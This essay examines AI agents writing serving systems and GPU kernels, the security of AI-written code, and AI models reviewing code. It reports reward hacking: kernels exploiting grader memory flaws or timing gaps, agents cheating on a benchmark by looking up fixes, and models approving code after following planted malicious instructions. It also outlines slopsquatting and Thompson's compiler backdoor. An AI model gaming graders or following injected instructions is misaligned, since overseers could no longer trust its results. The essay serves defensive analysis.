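In *VibeServe*, Kamahori, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write entire serving systems, each for one model, one kind of hardware and one kind of work. An engine like vLLM has to support hundreds of such combinations, while a system built for one can leave out code that only the others need. Engineers have long known this, but building a new engine for every case would have cost more than it saved.

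The user supplies the reference implementation, a program that checks accuracy, a speed test and a description of the hardware. One agent decides which improvement to try and records what has failed. A second writes the code, a third judges whether it is correct, and a fourth measures its speed. The system saves every version that passes, so the agents can return to an earlier one if a change turns out badly.

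| Task | Compared with | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with an 8-billion-weight model, Nvidia H100 | vLLM | About equal |
| Chat with a 397-billion-weight model, four AMD chips | SGLang, tuned by the researchers | 2.33 times |
| Code editing, Nvidia H100 | vLLM | 5.95 times |
| Many questions about one long text, Nvidia L4 | vLLM | 3.45 times |
| Live speech recognition, Nvidia L4 | vLLM with a plugin | 1.69 times |
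| Structured data, MacBook | Plain decoding | 2.6 times |
| Image generation, MacBook | The model's reference code | 6.27 times |
| Image generation, Nvidia H100 | The model's reference code | 1.27 times |

*Let AI Agents Write Your Serving Stack with VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises its speedups on the unusual tasks as 1.69 to 6.27 times. That range leaves out image generation on the H100, where the delay fell by 21.4 percent, from 873 to 687 milliseconds. Some comparisons were also easier than others. No standard engine could run the image model, so its results were compared with unoptimised code.

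Most of the gain in code editing came from knowing the task in advance. When a user asks a model to fix a bug, most of the new file is identical to the old one. The agents' system predicts that the next tokens will match the old file and checks 16 of them in one pass, which is speculative decoding without a draft model. The researchers specified the interface for this in the task, and OpenAI already offered its customers a similar one, so the agents' contribution was a good implementation.

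In the AMD test, the researchers also gave VibeServe the same amount of time to improve SGLang. VibeServe's new system was then only 1.37 times as fast as the improved SGLang, so SGLang itself must have become about 1.7 times as fast as before. Much of the advantage therefore came from the agents' tuning and did not require a new engine. An operator who improves an existing engine also benefits from other people's bug reports, which a system with a single user won't have.

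Some speedups change the calculation. An image model of this kind normally runs twice at each step, once with the user's description and once without it, and uses the difference to follow the description more closely. On the MacBook, the agents' system ran the model without the description only once every 16 steps and reused the result in between. This made the program much faster, but the images will differ from those of the original method. The accuracy check that the user supplied determines whether they count as correct.

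The accuracy check mattered in other tasks too. When the task was to answer questions about one long text, the first six versions failed the check while the agents worked out how to cache two kinds of state. Kamahori and colleagues note that mistakes in this cache silently corrupt the answers. On the H100, several attempts to speed up image generation altered the images or produced invalid numbers. Without a good accuracy check, some of these versions might have scored well on the speed test.

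### How programs fool their graders

The loop rewards whatever the grader measures, so it can favour a program that scores well without doing the required work. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen even if the model doesn't intend to cheat. If one attempt in a thousand happens to exploit a flaw in the grader, that attempt will probably look like the fastest version, and the system will keep it.

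In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing kernels. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code. Outsiders tried them and found that one kernel with a claimed 150-fold speedup was actually about three times slower. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in how the grader handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

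A kernel that does nothing can pass a test if its output memory already holds the correct answer. This can happen when a grader runs the reference version first and then releases the memory that holds its output without erasing it. The new kernel requests memory of the same size and may receive the same block. The grader then finds the correct answer there and records an extremely fast success.

In the same month, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models' abilities, published results on a version of KernelBench from which it had removed problems that a kernel could pass without doing the intended work. In some of these problems, the correct outputs were always close to zero. With both tolerances set at 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros passes whenever all the correct outputs are within 0.01 of zero, and it runs about as fast as a kernel can.

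The later paper *KernelEvolve* reports a pass on all 250 KernelBench problems, the number in the set before METR filtered it. Unless Meta corrected the flawed problems or checked them more strictly, some of them were easier to pass than they seem. The results on Meta's own operations and production models are better evidence.

A program can also appear faster than it is by finishing its work after the timer stops. A GPU runs tasks from queues while the CPU does other work. If a kernel places its work in a queue that the timer does not track, the timer stops before the work has finished. A careful grader waits for every queue to empty before stopping the timer and checking the output.

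The models in both 2025 cases were much weaker than those of 2026. Better models write more kernels that really are fast, but they may also be better at finding loopholes. Sakana responded by tightening its grader, and later systems have added other protections.

VibeServe's agents can read the reference implementation and the accuracy check but cannot change them. A separate agent judges correctness without seeing the notes of the agent that wrote the code, because an agent that both writes and judges may relax its standards to get a difficult improvement accepted. The judge runs the accuracy check and then reads the code for signs of cheating, such as stored answers to the test prompts or shortcuts that skip the model. The system measures speed only after a version has passed.

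Kamahori and colleagues seem to go too far in claiming that a judge with a fresh start cannot quietly weaken its standards. In every task the judge ran on the same coding tool as the writer, so it may overlook the same mistakes. The judge also relies on the accuracy check, which the researchers treat as the final authority on correctness, though they acknowledge that fully verifying a serving system's accuracy is an unsolved problem.

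### What random tests miss

An honest grader can still miss a fault that appears only on a few inputs. If a kernel gives a wrong result on a share p of inputs, the probability that n random tests all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the kernel fails on one input in 10,000 and the grader runs 1,000 tests. The chance that every test passes is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. The grader would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95 percent chance of catching the fault. In general, if the kernel fails on a small fraction p of inputs, the grader needs about 3/p tests for the same chance.

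Such a rare fault can still affect most answers. If the kernel runs once per token in each of a model's 32 layers, a 500-token answer takes 16,000 runs. If the failures are independent, about 80 percent of answers will include at least one. Many of these errors would be too small to change a word, but some might change one.

Running more tests often takes little time. If a test takes one millisecond, 30,000 tests take half a minute. Testing for a fault that occurs on one input in a million would take three million tests, or about 50 minutes. That is too slow to repeat for every attempt but reasonable for the version that goes into service.

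The formula holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose a kernel processes text in pieces of 256 tokens and makes a mistake whenever the last piece is incomplete. If every test prompt is a multiple of 256 tokens long, the kernel will pass every test, even though nearly all real prompts would trigger the fault. Engineers therefore have to choose awkward cases deliberately, such as a prompt of one token, a full cache or an unusual batch size. The compiler fault that affected Claude in 2025 appeared only at certain batch sizes.

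Testing the whole model helps catch mistakes that matter in practice, because it uses realistic inputs. But random variation in the scores can hide small mistakes, as it did at Anthropic in 2025.

### Checking the algebra instead of the numbers

A test's error tolerance can hide a fault that occurs on every input. Suppose a kernel has to add 10,000 numbers, each close to 1. If the relative tolerance is 0.01, the grader accepts any total within about 100 of the correct total. A kernel that always leaves out 50 of the numbers would pass every test, however many the grader runs.

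OpenAI uses a tool called FpSan to help check the kernels that Sol writes. It works with kernels in Triton and Gluon, two open-source languages that OpenAI maintains. Triton's *Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan)* explains that the tool replaces a kernel's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Two correct versions of a kernel should then give exactly the same output, so the comparison doesn't have to allow for small differences.

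FpSan turns each floating-point number into an integer with the same number of bits, keeping 0 and 1 as they are and scrambling most other values. The kernel adds, subtracts and multiplies these integers, and any result above the largest value wraps around to the beginning, like the hours on a clock. FpSan then turns the results back into floating-point form. They are useless as answers, but engineers can compare them with the results of another version of the kernel put through the same process.

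For example, 8-bit numbers wrap around at 256. Suppose three inputs become 200, 100 and 30. Adding them from left to right gives 300, which wraps to 44, and then 74. Adding 100 and 30 first gives 130, and adding 200 gives 330, which also wraps to 74. A faulty kernel that skips the last number gives 44 instead of 74, an obvious difference even if the skipped number was tiny in the original arithmetic.

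Attention also needs exponentials. FpSan replaces the exponential function with powers of a fixed whole number. This preserves the rule that exp(x + y) = exp(x) × exp(y), so a kernel can use that rule to rearrange its calculations and still pass.

cp4space's *Schanuel’s conjecture and the semantics of FPSan*, a blog post by one of the tool's developers, sets out when two equivalent versions are certain to agree. They may use only addition, subtraction, multiplication, exponentials and the constants −1, 0 and 1. The values of the inputs must also not affect which instructions the kernel runs. These conditions cover matrix multiplication and most of attention, which account for much of a language model's work.

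The proof also depends on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory that mathematicians generally believe to be true. If the conjecture were false, FpSan might reject a correct kernel, but it would not accept more faulty ones.

There is no matching guarantee that a faulty kernel will fail the test. Triton says only that mistakes tend to change the result. FpSan also tests particular inputs, so it can't reveal faults in parts of the kernel those inputs never reach. FpSan makes each test more sensitive, but engineers still have to choose the awkward lengths and batch sizes to test.

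FpSan also ignores rounding errors, which can be serious. It treats every order of addition as correct, so it would accept a kernel that loses small numbers by adding them to very large ones. It does not model infinities, invalid numbers or the exact behaviour of formats with very few bits. It can raise false alarms about square roots and logarithms because it does not preserve rules such as √x × √x = x. Triton recommends also using ordinary numerical tests.

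A mathematical proof that two versions always agree would be stronger than any of these tests. Researchers have proved some highly optimised CPU programs correct, but GPU programs are harder to prove correct because thousands of threads run at once and must wait for one another at the right moments. FpSan does not replace a check of that coordination.

### Does anyone need to read the code?

Engineers at OpenAI have compared AI-written code to compiler output. Programmers almost never read the machine instructions a compiler produces. They test the finished program, and if it works, they trust the compiler. On this view, line-by-line review is a habit from when people wrote the code, and people should now put their effort into describing the task and testing the result.

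Review would be slow. Shan and colleagues report that some Jalapeño kernels run to about 3,000 lines of low-level code. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reader would need 15 hours to review one. The loop might produce a faster version before the reader finished, and the reader would then have to start again.

The usual distinction between a compiler and a model is that a compiler applies fixed rules. Engineers can study those rules once and rely on them for every program, and when they find a mistake, they can correct it for everyone. A model may write two different kernels in response to the same request, so a careful review of one reveals little about the other. Rewriting the model's instructions might prevent a mistake from recurring, but nobody can be sure.

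The loop selects kernels that run fast and pass the tests, so it favors any fault that makes a kernel faster without failing a test. A compiler does not choose its instructions based on whether they will pass the programmer's tests. Passing is therefore weaker evidence that a kernel is correct if it came from the loop than if it came from a compiler, unless engineers also run tests that the model never saw.

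OpenAI's engineers could answer that compilers fail too, and that nobody could have found the TPU compiler fault that affected Anthropic by reading Anthropic's own code. Human review is also unreliable, since people write faulty kernels and other people approve them. In 2026, a bug that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning got past both human and automated reviewers.

Reading code is most useful for finding faults that tests are unlikely to trigger. For example, a kernel might contain an instruction that applies only to one particular input. Random tests would almost never reach it, but a reader could notice it in a minute and ask why it was there. Random tests are also unlikely to trigger many security defects, because an attacker chooses the input and has no reason to choose a typical one. Engineers could concentrate on reading a kernel's conditional branches and memory address calculations,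 and leave most of the arithmetic to tools like FpSan.

It's unclear how much of this code OpenAI's engineers read. Shan and colleagues write that people took part in the early kernel work for Jalapeño but that OpenAI later relied on a larger internal version of Codex, its programming tool. Codex wrote the kernels for DeepSeek's unusual form of attention without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, however, stresses in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that talented engineers have to guide the models. Both accounts could be true if the engineers set the goals and design the tests. OpenAI says it has invested in tools to check Sol's kernels but does not mention whether anyone reads the kernels before they process customers' requests.

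## Is infrastructure code written by AI less secure than code written by people?

AI agents often write code that works but that an attacker could exploit. It is harder to say whether people do better, because most studies test only AI models. One study of cloud configuration compared models with people and found that the models did worse, but the two groups were doing different tasks.

"Less secure" can mean more flaws per line of code, more flaws in the finished system, or more flaws left after review. Suppose AI-written code has half as many flaws per line as a person's, but the person produces three times as much code with AI help. The finished system then has one and a half times as many flaws. If reviewers also have less time for each change, they will miss a larger share of those flaws.

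Most security tests of AI models count how many finished programs contain a flaw. The cloud study counts problems per component. Studies inside companies come closest to measuring the flaws that get past review.

### Tests of finished programs

The scores for the newest models come from SusVibes, a set of 186 coding tasks based on past security flaws in open-source Python projects. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) made each task by finding a change that repaired a flaw, going back to the version just before it, and removing the whole feature that contained the flaw. An agent then had to write the feature again from a description of what it should do. One set of tests checks whether the new code works, and another checks whether it is secure.

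One task involves the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular tool for building websites. When an account has no usable password, a secure version performs a dummy check so that the response takes about as long as for any other login. An agent's version returned immediately, so an attacker could measure response times to find out which usernames exist. This version still gave the correct result every time and passed ordinary tests.

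In the original study, the agent that completed the most tasks used Claude 4 Sonnet. Its code worked in 57 percent of tasks but was both working and secure in only 11.8 percent. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a public ranking, extends SusVibes to newer models. Endor Labs sells security tools for AI coding agents, so it benefits from low scores, but academic researchers designed the original test. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports the company's results up to September.

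| Model and agent software | Tested | Code works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-Agent | February 2026 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor | April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | By September 2026 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | By September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | By September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

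Haynes calls the latest improvement a step change because the secure share of working code rose from about 30 to about 42 percent, although Opus 5 had already reached 44 percent. Fable 5.1 scores higher overall because more of its code works.

Small differences in the table mean little. Haynes's counts imply a total of 179 tasks, so Fable 5.1's lead over Astra is about six tasks. Some agents cheated by looking up the original fix in the project's history, so Endor Labs added checks to catch them. The secure score for one GPT-5.4 run, dated 18 March, is 17.3 percent in an early version of the ranking and 21.8 percent in a later one.

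A second test gives similar results in more languages. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) starts from 150 real flaws in projects written in seven languages. It turns each flaw into three tasks, in which an agent has to write missing functions, missing files, or a large part of the program. The six agents tested wrote working code for 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the 450 tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure for 25.1 percent of the tasks. It succeeded at all three sizes for only 12 percent of the flaws.

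These tasks are harder than average. Wu and colleagues favoured large projects and flaws that took changes to many files and lines to fix when they selected from public records. Their task descriptions also never mention security. Agents almost always failed when security depended on a rule that the description left out, such as who may read a particular record. A human programmer given the same description might fail too, but could ask a colleague.

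*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests the security of AI-written programs by attacking them. Models wrote 28 kinds of backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server, in each of 14 programming frameworks. The gateway in front of an inference engine is this type of program. Security experts wrote the attacks. Some send harmful requests, such as one to read files outside the permitted folder, and others search the program's database for unprotected passwords. A successful attack proves that a program is insecure, but a program that withstands them all may still have other flaws.

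In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 wrote working code for 60 percent of the 392 tasks, more than any other model. No model wrote code that both worked and survived the attacks for more than 35 percent of the tasks. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes a newer run of the 28 backends in one framework. In that run, 26 programs worked and 17 of those survived the attacks, or 61 percent of the 28 tasks. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of framework, since the 2025 models did worse in less popular ones.

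Security advice helped in the newer run. When the prompt was written to match the attacks, 23 of 27 working programs withstood them. On SusVibes, naming the exact type of flaw to avoid raised Claude 4 Sonnet's secure score only from 11.8 to 15.1 percent, but that model was older and had to fit its code into large existing projects instead of starting from scratch.

### What would people score?

None of these tests can show that agents write less secure code than people. SusVibes contains only features that people first wrote with a flaw, so the original programmers would score zero. Comparing that score with Fable 5.1's 37.4 percent is unfair because it ignores the features that people got right the first time. Wu and colleagues also started from known flaws. Vero and colleagues did not, but they used human-written programs to refine their attacks and ranked only models.

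A fair test would give programmers and agents the same descriptions and amount of time, then run the same attacks on both sets of programs. *Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) cites similar experiments with older AI assistants, which were far weaker than today's agents. Programmers who used the assistants wrote less secure code than those who didn't, yet felt more confident about it.

### Cloud configuration

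Shaw's own study covers infrastructure as code. Operators often describe the machines, networks and permissions they want in a text file, and a tool such as Terraform then creates them. Mistakes in the file take effect as soon as the tool runs. If the file opens a port to the whole internet, strangers can reach an inference server that has no login, as they can with thousands of Ollama servers.

Shaw sent 100 requests to each of 12 model configurations, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and obtained 1,196 files. Three automatic scanners checked these files and 634 files written by people for risky settings. Shaw then divided the number of warnings by the number of resources, such as servers or storage areas, that each file creates.

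Small files get more warnings per resource, whoever wrote them. Human-written files had 4.51 warnings per resource if they created a single resource and 1.10 if they created twenty or more. Shaw therefore compared files of similar size. AI-written files had 4.9 times as many warnings as human ones when they created a single resource and 1.4 times as many when they created twenty or more, though the difference for the larger files could be due to chance. Averaged over all sizes, every model configuration had between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human rate. A cluster that serves a large model needs many resources, so the result for large files may be more relevant to serving stacks.

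The requests explain some of the difference. Fifty-two of the 100 asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open port for remote login, so code that followed the request triggered a warning. Without those requests, the models' rate was still 2.40 to 3.87 times the human rate. Only 15 requests left security entirely to the model. The ratio for these was 4.01, but it fell to 2.50 when an independent auditor sorted the requests differently.

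The human files also came from public collections of production-style and reference configurations. People may have revised these files many times, while each model answered once. A scanner's warning also doesn't show that an attack would succeed. Shaw's results are therefore good evidence that operators should check a model's first draft, but weaker evidence that a careful engineer would do better on the same request.

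Many configurations written by people are unsafe too. *TerraProbe* (2026) cites a survey that found overly broad administrator rights in 84.5 percent of Terraform projects. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) cites industry estimates that configuration mistakes cause nearly 23 percent of cloud security incidents.

### Packages that do not exist

A model can also endanger a program by recommending a package that does not exist. An attacker can ask popular models many programming questions and note which invented package names appear in the answers. The attacker then registers one of these names for free on PyPI or npm and uploads harmful code. Later, a programmer asks a similar question, gets the same name and installs the attacker's package.

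Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). It resembles the torchtriton attack on PyTorch, except that the attacker doesn't need to know the name of a private package.

In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

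Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries in November. The models had invented between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones. The lowest rate was no better than the 3.59 percent of GPT-4 Turbo, the best 2024 model.

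The five models had 104 invented names in common. An attacker who registers one of these could reach customers of four AI companies at once, although the registries' rules block some of the names.

Most invented names do no harm because the installation fails. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, someone registered 25 within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, while others may belong to researchers who want to keep attackers from using the names. A project that takes 50 package suggestions from a model that invents 4 percent of them will receive about two invented names. If 1 percent of such names have since been registered, about one project in 50 would install a stranger's package. The risk could be higher, since attackers would choose the names that models suggest most often.

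Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for six months. This did not noticeably increase registrations, though the sample was too small to detect a moderate effect. The models also recommended at least 23 package names that attackers had previously used to publish malware. The registries have removed those packages, but the models still suggest the names.

Churilov tested models that answered a single question. An agent that can search the registry will detect a missing package, but once an attacker has registered the name, the search succeeds and gives less sign of a problem. A list of approved packages protects better, because a new package isn't on it. People also get package names wrong, and attackers have long registered likely misspellings, but Churilov did not measure how often people make this mistake.

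### Code review inside companies

In most software companies, a colleague reviews each proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. The reviewer may catch flaws in an agent's code before they reach customers.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. The engineers nearly met the goal in the tenth month, by which time the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-written.

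Each reviewer then had to handle about twice as many changes. Automated reviews soon covered more pull requests than human reviews did, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting.

Even so, the rates at which engineers reversed or later repaired changes stayed flat, which is evidence against a collapse in quality. But at a constant rate, doubling the number of changes also doubles the number of faulty ones. Reversals and repairs are also weak evidence about security, because engineers repair a flaw only after somebody notices it, and people have little reason to examine a feature that works.

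The results come from a company that welcomed AI and put no limit on its use, so they may not apply elsewhere. He and colleagues cite mixed findings from other studies. In some, projects accepted fewer pull requests from agents than from people, and programmers later rewrote more of the agents' code. In one controlled experiment, code people wrote with AI was no harder to maintain than code written without it.

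Careful review is expensive. In Endor Labs' test, Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions, of which 67 were secure. An engineer would have to check all 156 to find the secure ones. Haynes assumes each check takes half an hour at $100 an hour, for a total of $7,800, while running the model cost $672. The half hour is a guess, and automatic security tests or AI reviewers could shorten it. But if a company keeps human review, cheaper models won't reduce the cost of that review, and each extra working solution will add to it.

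Anthropic stated in June 2026 that its staff had judged Claude's code worse than its own engineers' code in late 2025 and close to equal since then. The staff know the code well, which outside researchers do not. But these are opinions from the company that sells the model, and they concern general quality, not security. An engineer could rate two programs as equal without noticing that one reveals which usernames exist.

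Failures in live services are also hard to interpret. Amazon had an outage in December 2025 that involved its coding agent, Kiro, and attributed it to access controls. If that is correct, a person with the same permissions could have caused the same outage, so the incident is little evidence about the quality of AI-written code. It does suggest that companies should limit what an agent can change, even if the agent writes good code.

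### Would people have done better?

People wrote many of the flaws in today's inference engines and sometimes copied them between projects, as with ShadowMQ. Defenders of AI-written code can fairly object that critics compare agents with an ideal programmer rather than real ones. But agents copy flaws too, and people's mistakes don't show that agents would have done better.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues measured this copying in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), using 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. In both tasks of a pair, an agent had to write the same missing code. The only difference was that similar code elsewhere in the project was safer in one version than in the other. For example, only one version might contain a check that keeps the program within its reserved memory.

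The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was less safe. The effect appeared in every agent tested, including those based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Sun and colleagues also gave agents 96 web backend tasks from an extension of BaxBench introduced in *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025). Insecure programs in neighbouring folders lowered the share of secure solutions by only 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighbouring programs. The effect may be smaller because the agents didn't need those programs for their task.

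The agents could often have avoided the flaws. When Sun and colleagues asked them to review their own insecure code, the agents found the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases. When asked why they had written it that way, they cited similar code elsewhere 76.5 percent of the time. Telling agents to be careful with existing code reduced the copying but didn't stop it, and telling them to follow the project's style increased it.

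Agents also wrote more secure backends when the neighbouring programs were secure, so repairing old flaws improves the code that agents write next. Letting an agent work unsupervised on an inference engine with many unsafe uses of pickle would therefore be risky.

AI could also make it practical to rewrite old code in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which prevent most mistakes that let a program read or write outside its reserved memory. AI models have already helped move Bun to Rust. A similar rewrite of video decoders could prevent overflows like the one that exposed vLLM servers.

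Most of the other ways to take over an inference server do not depend on memory errors. Unsafe pickle messages, management functions without a login, and chat templates that run commands would all be possible in Rust. Much of the vulnerable code is in Python, which already prevents ordinary programs from writing outside their memory. An AI model that translates an engine faithfully will reproduce its unsafe features. If engineers test the translation only by comparing it with the old engine, a version that still broadcasts its weights to anyone who connects will pass.

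## What changes when a lab's own model writes the software that serves it?

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Some of that code keeps the service running. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Claude also checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged, and checks project designs for security problems at the planning stage.

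A model can write a program, review it and then run on it. Three things could go wrong. When the model reviews the program, it may overlook the same mistakes it overlooked when writing it. A tool that somebody has tampered with may pass the tampering on to tools that engineers build with it. Or a model may deliberately write harmful code. A defence against one of these problems may not work against the others.

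### Does a model notice its own mistakes?

Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. That is a real gain, because those bugs had got past whatever checks the company used at the time. But Anthropic attributes the faulty code to its engineers, so the result shows how well Claude reviews people's code, not its own. Anthropic does not say how many incidents it examined or how many false alarms the reviewer raised.

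Who writes a change can affect how many of its flaws a reviewer catches. In a hypothetical example, engineers propose 10,000 changes, and 100 of them are flawed. A reviewer who misses 20 percent of the flaws lets 20 flawed changes through, or 0.2 percent of all changes. If the reviewer has the same blind spots as the writer and misses 80 percent instead, 80 get through, or 0.8 percent.

Adding more copies of the writer as reviewers helps less than adding reviewers with unrelated blind spots. In the example, another reviewer with unrelated blind spots would cut the 20 remaining flaws to four. Another copy of the writer, if it also missed 80 percent of what was left, would cut the 80 only to 64. A laboratory therefore needs to know how often its reviewer misses mistakes that its own model makes. Testing the reviewer on bugs that people planted could greatly underestimate that rate.

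Part of the problem comes from how engineers set up the review. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate code and other actions. The models rated the same work in the conversation where they had just produced it and in a new conversation. They were more lenient in the original conversation, especially towards faulty work. In a test on real bug reports, a model in a new conversation gave a working solution a higher rating than a faulty one 99 percent of the time. That fell to 89 percent when the model wrote and rated the code in a single response.

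In another test, Khullar and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the project's files. Models that had followed the instructions were up to five times as likely to approve the resulting code if they judged it in the same conversation. Letting them reason more did not reliably help. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself, so the effect seems to come from where the code appears in the conversation.

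Starting a new conversation is easy but may not be a sufficient remedy. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. The same model then reviewed them. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6 percent on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, and reviews in the original session scored 27.1 percent, a difference that chance could explain. Song asked for a list of errors, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating, so a new conversation may make a model rate its work less generously without helping it find more errors.

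### Do other models notice more?

Song also compared two reviews by the same model with one review by that model and one by another company's model. The mixed pair found 56.7 percent of the planted errors and the matching pair found 42.7 percent. The gain may have come from the outside model being a better reviewer rather than from using different models, since two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did about as well as the mixed pair. A small, cheap model from another company did no better than the original model reviewing itself.

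Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warned that it makes AI systems less useful for supervising one another.

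Multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and recorded which tests each program failed. If two programs each fail 3 of 10 tests and their failures are unrelated, they should share 0.9 failures on average. About two thirds of the pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts. The overlap was larger for the unusual inputs that ordinary testing is most likely to leave out, such as the largest value a program has to accept.

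Nogueira and colleagues then had groups of programs vote on each answer. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent. That was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs' mistakes had been unrelated. When one model wrote all five programs, the figure fell to 24 percent.

One result from this study seems to contradict the finding about accurate models. The stronger models made more distinctive mistakes than the weaker ones, although each kept repeating its own. The two studies measured different things, and most of the twelve models were small or old. Neither result settles how much the mistakes of two of today's best models would overlap when they review a serving system.

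In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested whether coding agents make the same mistakes by repeating a well-known 1986 experiment. In the original, 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs often failed on the same inputs. For the new study, coding agents from several companies wrote 48 programs, and each ran on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been unrelated.

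Most of the overlap came from one geometry problem. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is useful. But the benefit was uneven. A single bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and voting removed those easily. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, while the other 5,452 failed on about 416 inputs each, close to the maximum of 419. Voting therefore removed almost all the mistakes that only one member of a group made, but had almost no effect when two members made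 the same mistake.

A written specification can catch mistakes that every reviewer shares. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, planted bugs in short programs and asked models to review them without saying what the programs should do. Claude found five textbook mistakes in every run. It did worse when spotting the bug depended on a rule outside the code. One program swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft, and in all five runs Claude described the swapped values as the official rule. Google's Gemini caught the swap every time, but all four reviewers missed an error involving a rule for medical codes.

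Tests based on written rules caught every bug, though Zietsman wrote them with the planted bugs in mind and the experiments were very small. The distinction still matters for serving software. A kernel usually has a reference implementation, so a program can check the kernel against it without relying on a reviewer's opinion. The rules for which customers may share a cache or who may download the weights have no reference implementation. They come from contracts and company policy, and a reviewer who sees only the code may assume that whatever it does is intended.

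Newer models may also find bugs that older ones missed. Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the code behind the 2026 bug that had made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning, including the related code that the bug depended on. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Two versions of Claude therefore don't miss exactly the same bugs, and a lab could benefit from repeating its old reviews whenever it releases a better model.

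### Compromises that source code does not reveal

All these reviews examine source code, the text that programmers and models write. But a computer runs the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code, and those instructions may not match it.

Ken Thompson, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 Turing Award lecture, explained how an attacker could exploit this. Thompson had helped create the Unix operating system, whose compiler for the C language was itself written in C. Engineers therefore used the existing compiler to build each new one. The attack has four steps:

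1. The attacker adds a few lines to the compiler's source code. When the compiler translates Unix's login program, these lines insert a secret password that always works. Anyone who reads the compiler's source would notice them.
2. The attacker adds more lines, which act when the compiler translates a compiler. They insert both sets of lines into the result.
3. The attacker builds this version and installs it as the official compiler.
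4. The attacker deletes all the added lines from the source code.

The source code is now clean, but when engineers use the installed compiler to build a new compiler from it, the installed compiler puts both sets of lines back. The login program still accepts the secret password, though no source code contains a trace of it.

Compilers routinely retain information that their source code no longer contains. For example, C programmers write \v for a control character whose numeric code is 11. The first compiler to support \v needs the number 11 in its source. After engineers have installed that compiler, they can write \v instead of 11 in the source of the next one. The installed compiler replaces \v with 11, so the new compiler still contains the number.

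Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's conclusion: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same attack could hide in other programs that handle programs, or in the instructions built into a chip, where it would be harder to find.

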